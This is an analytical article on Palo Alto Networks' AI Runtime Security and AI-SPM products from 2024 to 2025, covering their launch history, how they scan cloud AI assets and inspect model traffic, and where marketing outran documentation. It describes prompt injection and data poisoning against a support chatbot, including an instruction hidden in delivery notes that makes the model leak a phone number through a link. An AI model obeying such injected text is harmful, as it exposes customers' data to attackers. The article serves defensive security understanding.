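# Palo Alto Networks' AI Runtime Security and AI Security Posture Management, 2024 to 2025

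## Background: the risks, the products and the 2024 launch dates

The American cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks began selling AI Runtime Security and AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM) in 2024. Both products are for organisations that build their own applications on AI models, such as a shop that puts a support chatbot on its website. AI-SPM lists the AI systems that a customer runs in the cloud and looks for risky settings and exposed data. AI Runtime Security inspects and can block messages to and from such systems while they run. In April 2025 the company launched a broader AI security platform, Prisma AIRS, and its current documentation covers AI Runtime Security under that name.

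Palo Alto Networks, based in Santa Clara, California, had revenue of $8.03 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 31 July 2024 and more than 15,000 employees, according to its *2024 Annual Report & Proxy Statement* (2024). It then organised its business around three platforms, which it called Strata (network security, mostly firewalls), Prisma (cloud security) and Cortex (tools for staff who detect and respond to attacks). AI-SPM was a module of Prisma Cloud, the cloud security platform. AI Runtime Security came from the network side, and customers manage it through Strata Cloud Manager, the console they also use for the company's firewalls. These origins partly explain why AI-SPM examines settings while AI Runtime Security examines traffic.

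### The parts of an AI application

In the AI-SPM documentation, Prisma Cloud's *Artificial Intelligence Security Posture Management*, the company takes a customer support chatbot apart to show what there is to protect. The model is the trained system that takes in text and produces text, here OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot does not contain GPT-4. It reaches the model through a model endpoint, an interface to which the application sends each request and from which it gets the answer back, and in this example the endpoint runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. (A company can also run a model itself. The documentation mentions Meta's Llama 2 on rented Amazon servers.)

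GPT-4 has no information about a particular customer's order, so the chatbot also has a plugin, a tool that looks up order status and account details in the customer database. That database is the inference dataset, meaning the data the application uses while answering. The training dataset consists of past customer conversations and support tickets. The chatbot's owner used it earlier to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, so that it would better answer the questions common in that business.

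Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The application passes the question to the endpoint, the plugin fetches the order record, GPT-4 composes a reply from the question and the record, and the application displays it. This lookup step is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. It makes the answers more useful, but it also means the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the database contents all reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way of determining which of them to follow.

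Prompt injection takes advantage of this with text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat window, for example telling the model to disregard earlier rules and list somebody else's purchases. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material the model will read later, such as the delivery notes on an order, and an innocent question about that order triggers it.

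Data leakage occurs when a model reveals sensitive information from its training data or from the data it uses while answering. The support chatbot might repeat a phone number from an old support ticket it was trained on, or show a database record to the wrong person. The owner can deal with the leaked record by restricting what the plugin may fetch. The phone number is a worse problem because sensitive data is very hard to detect once it has become part of a model, as Palo Alto Networks acknowledged in *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* (2024).

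Data poisoning happens earlier still, when an attacker tampers with the training data to plant a bias or a weakness in the model. Someone able to add false tickets to the chatbot's fine-tuning set could teach it to give wrong refund advice. Palo Alto Networks used the term "insecure output" in its launch announcement without defining it. It can be taken to mean a response that does harm once a person or a program acts on it. The examples in the company's *What's New in the NetSec Platform* are malicious responses and unsafe web addresses embedded in traffic. These threats can also combine. For example, an indirect injection might cause the chatbot to send a customer a link to a fraudulent payment page.

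The company's lists of threats differ between products. The Prisma Cloud documentation for AI-SPM lists eight kinds of attack but does not name prompt injection. The closest entry covers inputs crafted to trick a model into a wrong prediction. Several others cover attempts to copy a model, alter it or query it for information about its training data. The company usually put prompt injection first when it described AI Runtime Security.

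### Checking posture and inspecting traffic

Posture is the state of a system's settings, permissions and data exposure. A security team can check it before customers use the system. When Palo Alto Networks announced AI-SPM, it gave the example of a configuration mistake that exposes an internal chatbot, with access to protected intellectual property, to the public. A posture tool would find that the endpoint accepts requests without a login and that the model behind it draws on protected data, and would alert the team responsible. In another of the company's examples, a researcher keeps training data in a cloud storage bucket, and the data turns out to contain customers' personal details. Both scenarios are hypothetical and are not evidence that the product had caught such cases.

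For the support chatbot, a posture check would show who can open the store of old tickets, whether the tickets contain personal data, and whether strangers can reach the endpoint. It would not examine the messages users send. A security tool has to read prompts before they reach the model to catch injected instructions, and read replies before they reach the user to catch leaked records. But this inspection would miss a thief downloading a ticket store left open to the internet, because the download doesn't go through the chatbot.

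The distinction was less clear in Palo Alto Networks' marketing. The company wrote that AI-SPM could also watch data flows for sensitive information in model outputs, and that AI Runtime Security would also discover a customer's AI applications, models and datasets. It acknowledged that the lines between AI-SPM, data loss protection and data security "aren't always clear".

Poisoning illustrates the difficulty, because the company claimed that both products protect against it. An attacker plants the bad records before or during training, when there may be no chatbot traffic to inspect, and the company did not explain in May 2024 how AI Runtime Security would detect them. Palo Alto Networks gave a partial answer that November in *Empower Developers to Secure AI Applications Through Code* (2024), writing that developers could now submit batches of training data for scanning before they fine-tuned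 a model.

### The announcement of May 2024

Palo Alto Networks (2024) announced AI-SPM, AI Runtime Security and a third product, AI Access Security, on 7 May 2024 under the heading "Secure AI by Design". The main subject of the announcement was Precision AI, the company's brand name for a mixture of machine learning, deep learning and generative AI that it was building into all three of its platforms. The announcement also covered the use of AI against attackers who themselves use AI, and assistants to help security staff operate the company's products. Secure AI by Design initially included additions to the cloud platform that traced how an attacker might move from one weakness to the next, but by August the company was using the name for the three products alone.

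The company promised that AI-SPM would identify vulnerabilities and rank misconfigurations in models, applications and resources. It promised that AI Runtime Security would protect against prompt injection, insecure outputs and model denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a model until other users can no longer get answers. Palo Alto Networks' *A Brand New Fight* (2024), published the same day, gives a fuller account and divides the work by stage. AI-SPM would cover the supply chain, meaning the code, models and data from which developers assemble an application, and AI Runtime Security would cover the application once it was running.

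The runtime list in that post also included some much older network threats: malicious web addresses, command-and-control traffic (which an attacker uses to steer a compromised machine), and lateral movement (an intruder's spread from one machine to the next). As a firewall company, Palo Alto Networks already had products for these. The protection specific to AI was new, and the company said it would need no changes to the customer's code.

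Most of this described plans. Palo Alto Networks called the post "a sneak preview" and wrote that AI Runtime Security "is being designed to" prevent prompt injection. That day it published no detection rates or test results and named no customers for any of the three products. Its evidence of demand was also rather weak. It cited a finding by TechTarget's Enterprise Strategy Group, a market research firm, that 85% of businesses had either built their own language models into customer products or planned to. The figure does not separate plans from working systems. In the annual report a few months later, the chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told shareholders that he expected AI to enlarge the cybersecurity market significantly.

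AI Access Security covers employees' use of outside AI tools such as ChatGPT, into which they may paste confidential material. It does not protect applications that the employer builds. At the product's general release on 15 August 2024, Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Access by Design* (2024) described a catalogue of more than 600 outside AI tools, rules that an employer can set by role or department, and checks that stop sensitive data from going into unauthorised tools.

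### When the products became available

In May the company promised general availability, meaning ordinary sale, in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2024 and the first quarter of fiscal 2025. The fourth quarter ended on 31 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks shares rise following Q4 earnings beat* (2024), so the promise covered May to October.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
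| 7 May | Announcement of the three products, with general availability promised for the quarters either side of 31 July |
| 31 July | AI Runtime Security announced as available on Google Cloud, with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure to follow |
| 6 August | AI-SPM generally available |
| 15 August | AI Access Security generally available |
| October | AI Runtime Security supports AWS and Azure |
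| 19 November | API version of AI Runtime Security announced |

The October entry is pieced together from two versions of the launch post, which the company later edited. Patel (2024) wrote in *Secure AI Applications by Design. AI Runtime Security, Now Available* on 31 July that the product was available that day for Google Cloud, and that AWS and Azure would follow "in the coming weeks". A copy on the company's community site keeps that date and wording. On the company's own blog, the post is now dated 11 October 2024 and lists the product as available for all three clouds.

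Little else in the text changed. The blog version still includes an invitation to meet the company at Black Hat USA 2024, a security conference held in early August, and its screenshots are still stored in a folder of July uploads. Anyone who relied on the blog alone would date the launch ten weeks too late and assume that the product had covered three clouds from the start.

The wait for AWS and Azure support turned out to be more than eight weeks. In a press release that August, the company had been more specific and promised both "later in August". KBI.Media posted a copy of the release, *Palo Alto Networks Rolls out Secure AI by Design Portfolio*, on 13 August. The trade press is little help in checking this timing. Knowles (2024), in *Palo Alto Networks unveils AI-focused cybersecurity solutions*, reported the rollout on 14 August but stayed close to the press release and said only that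 support for the other two clouds would come later.

The company's release notes are better evidence, since customers use them to find out what their software can do. Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in October 2024* (2024) lists support for AWS and Azure, with software version 11.2.3-h1. Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in 2024* (2024), the company's summary of the whole year, gives the same month. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2024), the current documentation under the Prisma AIRS name, also gives that month and was last updated in May 2026.

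This and the new date on the blog post make it fairly safe to say that support for Google Cloud's two largest rivals arrived in October 2024, plausibly by 11 October, though the company gave no exact date. That was at least a month after the August promise but within the six months the company had allowed itself in May.

Palo Alto Networks announced availability on Google Cloud on 31 July, but its *What's New in September 2024* (2024) lists the feature under September, with version 11.2.3. In July the company was offering demonstrations and a free trial, and it told customers with prepaid credits for its software firewalls that they could spend them on the product immediately. This series of release notes begins in September, so the entry may record the first version documented there, after some customers already had the product. It could equally mean that the July launch was mainly commercial.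 The company published nothing that settles the question, so 31 July is best read as the date of the announcement.

The last date in the table is more certain because the blog post of 19 November and the release notes give the same month. For its first three months, until then, AI Runtime Security worked only in the network, where a software firewall inspected the traffic. From November, developers could also have an application's own code send each prompt and response to Palo Alto Networks for a verdict.

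## How AI Security Posture Management found risks in cloud AI systems

AI-SPM grew out of a tool for finding sensitive data in cloud storage, made by the Tel Aviv company Dig Security. Palo Alto Networks completed its acquisition of Dig on 5 December 2023, according to its *Enabling a comprehensive cloud data security solution for the Generative AI era* (2023). In July 2023, Dig Security (2023) had already announced features designed to show customers which data they were passing to large language models and to keep them from accidentally exposing it during training or use.

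Security firms call this kind of product data security posture management, or DSPM. It finds an organisation's data stores, identifies what they contain and checks who can access them. Palo Alto Networks added Dig's version to Prisma Cloud as a limited release, probably in February 2024, judging by the version number, 24.2.2. Customers still had to connect their cloud accounts through Dig's own console, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Cloud DSPM*. By August, Arora, the chief executive, counted DSPM as Prisma Cloud's 13th module and AI-SPM as its 14th. In the *Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), he introduced AI-SPM as an answer to a data problem, because protecting applications built on language models was an important reason to protect data in the cloud.

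Customers had to set up DSPM before they could use AI-SPM, which then started automatically unless someone switched it off. According to Prisma Cloud's documentation, DSPM was required because understanding data exposure is fundamental to protecting AI. An open endpoint is a minor problem if the model behind it was trained on public product manuals, but it may amount to a data breach if the model was trained on customers' support tickets. Without DSPM's classification of the data, AI-SPM would have had little basis for ranking the second risk above the first.

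### From scan to repair

The scanning is agentless, meaning the customer installs no extra software on the scanned machines and instead grants permissions in each cloud account. Palo Alto Networks' *System Components* distinguishes read-only permissions, which cover names, sizes, regions and logs, from scanner permissions, which let the product open the data itself. A component called the orchestrator reads the data on computers inside the customer's own cloud.

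For storage that the cloud provider runs, such as an Amazon S3 bucket, DSPM queries the provider's own interfaces. For a database the customer installed on a virtual machine (a rented computer in the cloud), it searches the disk for traces of database software. It then classifies a copy of the data so that the scan doesn't slow down the live system, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cases*. These two pages are undated, but Palo Alto Networks' May 2024 datasheet, *Prisma Cloud AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*, already mentions agentless scanning.

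In the datasheet, Palo Alto Networks promised that sensitive data never leaves the customer's cloud. But the types of data found, the file names and the number of matches do leave, and the company analyses activity logs in its own cloud. A file named after a patient or a lawsuit could reveal sensitive information.

AI-SPM uses the scan to build an inventory that staff can filter by model endpoint, training dataset, inference dataset and plugin. It links each model to the data behind it and to the people and programs with permission to use it. An ordinary list of cloud resources lacks these links, and the company explained them least. Its documentation does not explain how the product determined that a team had used a particular bucket's data to train a particular model. A likely source is the record of the fine-tuning job, where a cloud provider typically notes the base model and the location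 of the training files. If so, AI-SPM would have missed the link whenever a team trained a model elsewhere and uploaded the result.

Prisma Cloud's researchers wrote the built-in rules that check this inventory for risks. Customers could add their own by writing a query, such as one for every endpoint connected to health records, and saving it as a custom risk. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Features Introduced in December 2024* (2024), the company aligned the product's risk identification that month with the Top 10 for Large Language Models from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, and with NIST AI 600-1, the US standards institute's guidance on generative AI.

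The overview page counts findings by severity and lists the assets most at risk. Prisma Cloud also draws attack paths, which are chains of weaknesses an intruder could use to reach something valuable. From September 2024, an attack path to a data store also showed what kind of sensitive data the store held, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Features Introduced in September 2024* (2024).

The customer's staff were responsible for repairs, though Prisma Cloud made the handover easier over time. The December release could group several alerts about one asset into a single plan and send it to a colleague as a ticket or a Slack message. A month later, Palo Alto Networks' *Features Introduced in January 2025* (2025) announced AI-assisted repair instructions, some of them commands for staff to run. These were general Prisma Cloud features, and the company did not specify whether they covered AI-SPM's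 findings.

### Two risks in the support chatbot

The May 2024 datasheet lists six risks in a table, with the context AI-SPM adds to each to help staff judge its urgency. Two of the risks fit the support chatbot well.

The first is a deployment that allows anonymous access. AI-SPM would detect that the chatbot's model endpoint accepts requests from unauthenticated callers. It would also show that the model is GPT-4 and that the owner fine-tuned it on old support tickets containing phone numbers. A stranger calling the endpoint directly would bypass the chatbot and any instructions it adds, and could question the model about the tickets. Order records would be at risk only if the endpoint could reach the customer database. The owner's staff must then require a login, restrict which networks can reach the endpoint, and check past requests for signs of outside use.

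The other is a publicly writable training dataset. The detected fault is a storage permission that lets anyone on the internet add or change files in the ticket store. The added context is which models the owner trains on those files and who can use the models. A store that feeds a chatbot open to every customer therefore deserves attention before one that feeds an abandoned experiment. Removing the permission takes minutes, but finding out whether anyone used it takes longer because staff must compare the tickets with an earlier copy. If they find false tickets, they may have to retrain the model.

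All six entries in the table concern settings, and the remaining ones cover badly configured storage of past prompts, missing content filters, deployments reachable from outside the production environment, and AI systems whose data crosses regional borders.

### Claimed and documented coverage

When Palo Alto Networks put AI-SPM on general sale in August 2024, it illustrated the product's uses with three hypothetical scenarios. Two were the misconfigured internal chatbot and the researcher's bucket of personal data. In the third, a team tests an open-source language model without content guardrails on a virtual machine, and colleagues gradually come to rely on it for sensitive work. The company wrote that AI-SPM "can detect that this model is running" and who is using it.

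The third scenario is hard to square with the documentation. Prisma Cloud's original list of supported assets has four entries:

- Amazon Bedrock Provisioned Throughput, which is capacity that a customer reserves for a model on Amazon's Bedrock service
- Amazon Bedrock Agents, which connect a model to tools and company data
- Azure OpenAI deployments
- endpoints on Vertex, Google Cloud's AI service

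All of these are managed services, in which the cloud provider runs the model. The support chatbot qualifies because its GPT-4 endpoint is an Azure OpenAI deployment. The list excludes models that a team installs on a virtual machine, as in the documentation's example of Llama 2 on rented Amazon servers and the August scenario. It also leaves out Bedrock models that customers pay for by the request, so a developer who tried one that way may not have shown up in the inventory.

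Yet the May datasheet had already advertised an inventory that included "models deployed on virtual machines". On 3 September, Palo Alto Networks wrote in *Precision AI and Scale* (2024) that Prisma Cloud built an inventory of "managed AI assets", a narrower description. A few lines later, it made a claim as broad as the datasheet's, that customers could also discover shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without the security team's knowledge. Both statements can be true if the shadow AI runs on a managed service.

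Palo Alto Networks later added support for self-hosted models, which its *AI-SPM Supported Assets* lists as "unmanaged AI models" alongside the four original entries. According to the company's *Risks and Importance of Tracking*, Prisma Cloud searches virtual machines in all three large clouds for model files from Hugging Face, a public model library, and recognises 13 families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A file shows that someone has stored a model on the machine, but not whether the model is running or who is sending it questions, which the August scenario promised to show.

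Neither page has a date. Palo Alto Networks' monthly feature lists, from *Features Introduced in October 2024* (2024) to *Features Introduced in February 2025* (2025), do not list the addition. The September wording suggests that it came after the launch, but it could have come later that month, between October and February without being listed, or after February. It should not count as a feature of the product that went on sale in August 2024.

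### Conditions for an attack and signs of one

In the May datasheet, Palo Alto Networks wrote that customers could use AI-SPM to uncover "data poisoning, model inversion, and adversarial attacks". Model inversion means querying a model to infer sensitive facts about its training data, and adversarial attacks use inputs designed to make a model produce errors. The company's *Find your AI-SPM risk score*, an undated marketing page, goes further and promises to "prevent data poisoning" and to detect suspicious activity in AI pipelines.

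The documented risk rules detect misconfigurations and security flaws. AI-SPM could therefore find the writable ticket store, and closing it would prevent one route for poisoning, but the scan would not reveal whether anyone had already planted false tickets. It could also find an open endpoint in front of a model trained on personal data, but it would not detect model inversion through that endpoint, because an attacker's queries don't change the settings. It would help even less with adversarial attacks, which lie entirely in the input, because a posture scan can at most find a missing content filter. The word "uncover" is fair for the conditions that permit these attacks but unsupported for the attacks themselves.

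DSPM does monitor some activity by analysing the logs in which a cloud provider records operations on data stores. The company gives a detection time of under 15 minutes. This could catch a thief downloading the ticket store, and perhaps an unusual burst of changes to it. However, the documentation focuses on data theft and does not describe a way to judge whether a new training record is false.

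The log sources named for DSPM, such as Amazon's CloudTrail, record cloud operations, not what users ask and what the model answers. The datasheet also advertises scanning "prompt and output logs for evidence of model misuse or data exposure", but Prisma Cloud's AI-SPM documentation does not mention this. If a customer saved its chatbot's conversations in a bucket, DSPM could presumably classify those files like any others and report phone numbers in them, which would cover part of the "data exposure" claim. Nothing in the documentation supports the "misuse" claim, which would require software to read a conversation and recognise an attempt to abuse the model.

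The 2024 product probably did not track model use closely. Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Update* (2025), published that November, presented as new the ability to count from cloud logs how often a model had been called in the past 30 days, which is far simpler than reading the calls. Although the original list of supported assets had included Bedrock Agents, the same post introduced a dedicated inventory of AI agents, with the tools and sensitive data each could reach. It also introduced a check of AI software packages for known vulnerabilities.

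### Wiz, Microsoft and the claim to be first

In August 2024 Palo Alto Networks called its Secure AI by Design portfolio as a whole the "industry's first". That claim would be wrong for AI-SPM alone, because Wiz (2023), a rival cloud security company, announced a product with the same generic name on 16 November 2023, almost nine months before Palo Alto Networks' AI-SPM went on general sale. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) reported the launch the same day. Wiz claimed to be the first to offer AI-SPM among cloud-native application protection platforms, a category of combined cloud security products that included Prisma Cloud.

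Microsoft released a public preview of its own AI posture management on 6 May 2024, one day before Palo Alto Networks announced AI-SPM. Palo Alto Networks reached general availability first. Devicebase's *Deprecation of Bring your own License (BYOL) feature in vulnerability management*, a reprint of Microsoft's release notes, dates Microsoft's general release to 18 November.

| Company | Dates | AI services named |
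|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Announced 16 November 2023 | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon SageMaker and others |
| Microsoft | Preview 6 May 2024, general availability 18 November 2024 | Azure OpenAI, Azure Machine Learning, Amazon Bedrock |
| Palo Alto Networks | Announced 7 May 2024, general availability 6 August 2024 | Amazon Bedrock (reserved capacity and agents), Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex |

Palo Alto Networks', Wiz's and Microsoft's products worked in similar ways. In an undated post about Bedrock, Wiz described configuration rules, attack paths and a graph that connects a customised model to its fine-tuning job, its training data and whoever can reach that data. Microsoft's *AI security posture management (Preview)* also describes attack paths, along with recommendations and scans for vulnerable AI software libraries. Palo Alto Networks announced such scans only in November 2025. Palo Alto Networks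 named a Google service, which Microsoft's list of discovered services lacked, but Palo Alto Networks' original list did not include SageMaker or Azure Machine Learning, which Amazon's and Microsoft's customers use to build and train their own models.

Whether the claim holds for the whole portfolio depends on how one defines the bundle. Microsoft called itself the first security provider to offer "end-to-end" AI posture management, threat protection, data security and governance, and Palo Alto Networks was selling a similar set under one name.

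## How AI Runtime Security inspected AI traffic

AI Runtime Security inspects the messages that a posture scan misses. It began as a firewall. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security*, a feature note from July 2024, describes a "purpose-built firewall" for AI traffic. The company later added a second version that developers call from code, then named the firewall the network intercept and the new version the API intercept.

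### Discovery and its overlap with AI-SPM

To set up the network intercept, a customer first connects a cloud account to Strata Cloud Manager by running a Terraform template, a file that the tool Terraform uses to build cloud resources automatically. The customer also grants permission to read flow logs, which identify the machines that exchanged traffic, and DNS logs, which record the domain names those machines looked up. On Google Cloud, the results take up to 15 minutes to appear, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Onboard GCP Cloud Account in SCM*.

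The console then maps the traffic between users, applications, models and the internet. It shows in red the paths that no firewall protects, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Deploy AI Runtime Security*.

Palo Alto Networks wrote that discovery covered "AI and non-AI applications, models, and data", which sounds much like AI-SPM's inventory, and some assets did belong in both. AI-SPM's original list included Azure OpenAI deployments, Vertex endpoints and reserved capacity on Amazon Bedrock. All three also appear in *AI Models on Public Clouds Support*, Palo Alto Networks' later list of models for which customers could set rules in the network intercept.

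But the two products found these assets in different ways, so they could miss different ones. AI-SPM examined cloud resources and the data behind them, so it could list a model that nobody was using. AI Runtime Security could not, because an unused model produces no traffic. An application that pays for a Bedrock model by the request does produce traffic, but AI-SPM's original list left such models out. The network intercept's later list includes more than 20 Bedrock models in addition to reserved capacity.

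The two products' inventories overlapped least on datasets. A flow log can show that the support chatbot contacted the customer database, but not that the database holds phone numbers. AI-SPM got that information from DSPM. A customer who bought both products would have had two partly matching inventories, one in Prisma Cloud and the other in Strata Cloud Manager.

### Deployment, routing and decryption

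To protect a path on the map, the customer's staff choose the applications, the number of firewalls and the size of the virtual machines that will run the firewalls. The console generates another Terraform template, which they download and run. On Azure, the template builds a separate network for the firewalls and links the application's network to it.

A firewall can only inspect traffic that reaches it, so the Azure template also creates a route table, which sets where outgoing traffic goes. Staff must attach this table to the part of the network where the application runs.

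To protect applications in containers, which are packaged programs that share a machine, staff must also install a network component. It takes effect only after they label the containers and restart them, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Configure Strata Cloud Manager to Secure VM Workloads and Kubernetes Clusters*. The guide now carries the Prisma AIRS name, but its sample output is dated 13 August 2024, so this part of the procedure probably dates from the product's first weeks.

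Applications normally encrypt what they send to a model, so the firewall intercepts the connection to read it. It presents its own certificate to the application, decrypts and inspects the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the model. This works only if the application trusts the certificate, so staff must export a root certificate from the console and install it where the application runs.

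The same guide marks decryption as optional, which is misleading for AI threats. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Traffic on Managed AIRS for AWS*, which covers a later version of the firewall managed by the company, warns that threat inspection is "non-functional" without decryption. A firewall can block a connection to a known bad address without reading the contents, but it cannot find an injected instruction without reading them.

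The company's promise that customers would not have to change their code was therefore true in a narrow sense, but they did have to change network routes, trusted certificates and sometimes container settings. Gebala's *Prisma AIRS on Azure*, an independent engineer's account of building the later version in a lab, lists eight pitfalls in the management console.

The firewall sends AI traffic to a Palo Alto Networks cloud service for some of the inspection, and in October 2024 that service was in the United States, according to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security Setup Prerequisites* (2024). A European shop using the product would have sent its customers' questions, and any accompanying order records, to the United States. For AI-SPM, by contrast, the company promised that sensitive data never left the customer's cloud.

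### The three protections

A security profile defines what the service looks for and what the firewall does when it finds it. Staff can group models and give each group its own rules, and a default group covers any supported model they have not assigned. They can block a whole group, or allow it and set separate protections for requests and responses, as Palo Alto Networks' *Create Model Groups for Customized Protections* describes.

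| Protection | What it looks for | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Web addresses in harmful categories | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Prompt injection | Yes | No |
| Data | Sensitive data, such as card numbers | Yes | Yes |

Staff choose allow, alert or block for web addresses, and alert or block for prompt injection. An alert creates a log entry but lets the message through. A block stops the message, by default by cutting the connection, so the user may see only that the chatbot failed to answer. Palo Alto Networks later added an option to return an error message.

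Palo Alto Networks advertised protection against threats that these three protections do not cover. In September 2024, it listed denial of service against models among the threats, and the July feature note added training data poisoning. The documented profile has no setting for either. Customers could use the firewall's older protections against floods of connections, but those are not designed to recognise a small number of requests that each take a model a lot of computation to answer.

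Injection detection applies to the whole request, so the detector would at least scan an instruction hidden in an order's delivery notes. The 2024 launch post does not distinguish hidden instructions from those an attacker types directly, but Palo Alto Networks' November 2025 datasheet, *Prisma AIRS AI Runtime Security*, names both.

AI Runtime Security protected data with the company's existing data loss prevention service, which compares text with a library of data patterns. A pattern can be a simple template, such as the arrangement of digits in a card number, or a trained classifier. In the launch post, Patel counted "over 1,000 predefined and custom data patterns". Including custom patterns in the total is odd, because customers write them. The 2025 datasheet gives more than 1,000 for the predefined patterns alone.

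The check on web addresses also came from an older product, a filter that sorts websites into categories. The check has an additional use in AI applications because a link can carry data out of a company. Suppose the hidden instruction in the delivery notes tells the model to write a link to the attacker's website and add the customer's phone number to the end of the address. Web addresses often carry extra information this way, such as the words someone typed into a search box. When the application fetches the link or the customer clicks it, the request sends the phone number to the attacker's server.

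The firewall can stop this before the reply reaches the application if the website belongs to a blocked category. The data check might also recognise the phone number in the link.

### One message through the firewall

Palo Alto Networks' *Use Case* gives a sample configuration for a medical assistant that answers patients' questions and looks up their records. The page now uses the Prisma AIRS name, but the example was in the company's documentation by 14 April 2025, two weeks before Prisma AIRS launched.

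Suppose a patient asks what a blood test result means. The application finds the patient's record and sends it to the model with the question. The route table directs this request to the firewall, which decrypts it and has the cloud service check it. Under the sample profile, the firewall blocks the request if the service finds a prompt injection or a web address in any of 14 categories, including malware, phishing, newly registered domains and websites of unknown type. If the request is clean, the firewall forwards it to the model.

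The model's answer returns by the same route, and this time the service also checks for personal health information. It will probably find some, since the answer is about a blood test. In that case the sample profile only raises an alert, so the patient receives the answer and the hospital's security staff get a log entry.

This is a sensible setting, but the service's pattern matching can only detect health information, not determine whose it is. If the assistant mistakenly gave the patient somebody else's result, the firewall would deliver it with the same kind of alert. Blocking all health information would prevent that leak but make the assistant useless, so the application itself has to restrict which records it looks up for each patient.

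The sample profile also limits the delay to five seconds. If the check takes longer, the message goes through and the service reports any threat afterwards. Palo Alto Networks' *Create an AI Security Profile*, a later guide, describes an option to block the message instead, which interrupts harmless conversations whenever the service is slow.

### The API intercept

With the API intercept of November 2024, there is no firewall in the path, and the application's own code has to request each check.

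Palo Alto Networks published sample requests under the old product name. Each contains the text to check, the name of a security profile, and labels for the application, user and model. In one sample, someone poses as a bank manager and asks for a customer's account details. The service's response classifies the request as "malicious", recommends the action "block" and flags a prompt injection.

The API intercept recommends an action but does not block the prompt itself. The developer must write code that reads the recommendation and withholds a flagged prompt from the model. If the code only records the verdict, the prompt still reaches the model. The developer must also have the model's answer checked before showing it to the user. Because the developer's code does the blocking, the developer can decide what the user sees after a block, such as a message explaining the reason.

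In another sample, the service again returns "malicious", this time for a prompt that contains bank account and card numbers. A customer who pastes a card number into a support chat is careless at worst, so an application that suspended users based on this category would punish customers who meant no harm.

Palo Alto Networks' developer guide *AI Runtime Security*, as it stood on 3 April 2025, lists a limit of 2 megabytes of text and 100 web addresses for an immediate check, and 5 megabytes for a check whose results could come later. Each group of tenants (the company's term for customer accounts) could have only one security profile, so a bank's public chatbot and its internal coding assistant would have had to use the same rules if they belonged to the same group.

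| | Network intercept | API intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by the customer | Routes, certificates and some container settings | Application code |
| Coverage | Traffic routed through the firewall to supported models on Google Cloud, AWS and Azure | Any model in any environment, but only the text that the code submits |
| Decryption | Needed to read prompts and responses | Not needed, because the application already has the text |
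| Who stops a message | The firewall | The application's code |
| If a developer omits the call | No effect | The message goes unchecked |

The last row matters most as an application grows. If a developer adds an order summary to the support chatbot but forgets to call the API service, the new feature's messages reach the model unchecked, and the service has no record of them. The firewall would cover the feature without further work, as long as the feature ran in the same part of the network and used a supported model. Staff can also forget to route an application through the firewall, but the console's map is designed to reveal that mistake.

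A partial call is harder to notice than a forgotten one. A developer might submit the customer's question for checking but leave out the order record that the application adds to it, so an instruction hidden in the record would go unchecked. The company suggested that some customers would use both intercepts, and forgotten or partial calls are a good reason to do so.

### Capacity and payment

The network intercept's licence allows up to 10,000 AI transactions a day for each virtual processor (vCPU), the unit in which cloud providers rent out computing power. Palo Alto Networks listed this limit in its setup requirements of 23 October 2024 and again in *Explore OWASP Coverage in Prisma AIRS AI Runtime*, from the later Prisma AIRS period.

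At 10,000 transactions a day per vCPU, a chatbot with 200,000 daily transactions would need 20 vCPUs. Each firewall needs at least four, so the customer could run five of the smallest size, each covering 40,000 transactions a day.

Ten thousand transactions a day is about one every nine seconds, far below what a modern processor can handle for ordinary network traffic. The company called this a licensing limit, so little can be inferred from it about the firewall's speed. Neither document defines a transaction, and the definition could change the bill considerably. If an application calls its model twice to answer one question, and each call counts as a transaction, 200,000 transactions cover only 100,000 questions.

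Customers pay with Software NGFW (next-generation firewall) Credits, a prepaid currency for the company's software firewalls. They buy a pool of credits and create a deployment profile that sets the number of firewalls and the vCPUs for each. They then receive a code that activates all the firewalls in that profile, according to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security Licenses*. The licence covers the three AI protections and several of the company's older security services.

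The API intercept used the same credits, and existing credit holders could try it free for 90 days. This made the product easy to adopt for companies that already had Palo Alto Networks firewalls. It also means a customer's total credit spending doesn't show how much went to AI security.

### Performance claims and independent tests

In the launch post, Patel claimed "double the coverage of other cloud-based data security solutions on the market". The post names no competitor and does not define coverage, which could mean the number of data patterns, file types or applications. Even a fair count of patterns would not show how often the product finds real leaks or raises false alarms. The November 2025 datasheet repeats the claim of double coverage, again without explaining how it was measured, although competitors had had 15 months to improve.

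That datasheet also claims 99% accuracy in detecting malware, prevention of more than 90% of certain previously unknown attacks on web applications, and 40% better protection from web-based attacks. These figures concern conventional threats, and the datasheet gives no detection rate for prompt injection.

In November 2024, Palo Alto Networks claimed a "market first" for offering both a network and an API enforcement point in one product. It did not claim to have invented either. The claim is plausible but unproven, because the company provided no comparison with other suppliers.

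No outside tester appears to have published detection or false alarm rates for the 2024 product. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* selected nine filtering products and names seven of them. Those seven come from suppliers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Lakera, and none is from Palo Alto Networks.

TrueFoundry, which sells software for connecting applications to AI models, lists a later Palo Alto Networks product under prompt injection in its study *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*. The study used 400 samples for each task, about half of them harmful, which is enough for a rough comparison. A measured detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. But a test of the later product could not show how well the 2024 version worked.

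Independent testing of this kind of product is still developing. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (March 2026), a plan from the testing laboratory SecureIQLab, covers input and output security and false alarms.

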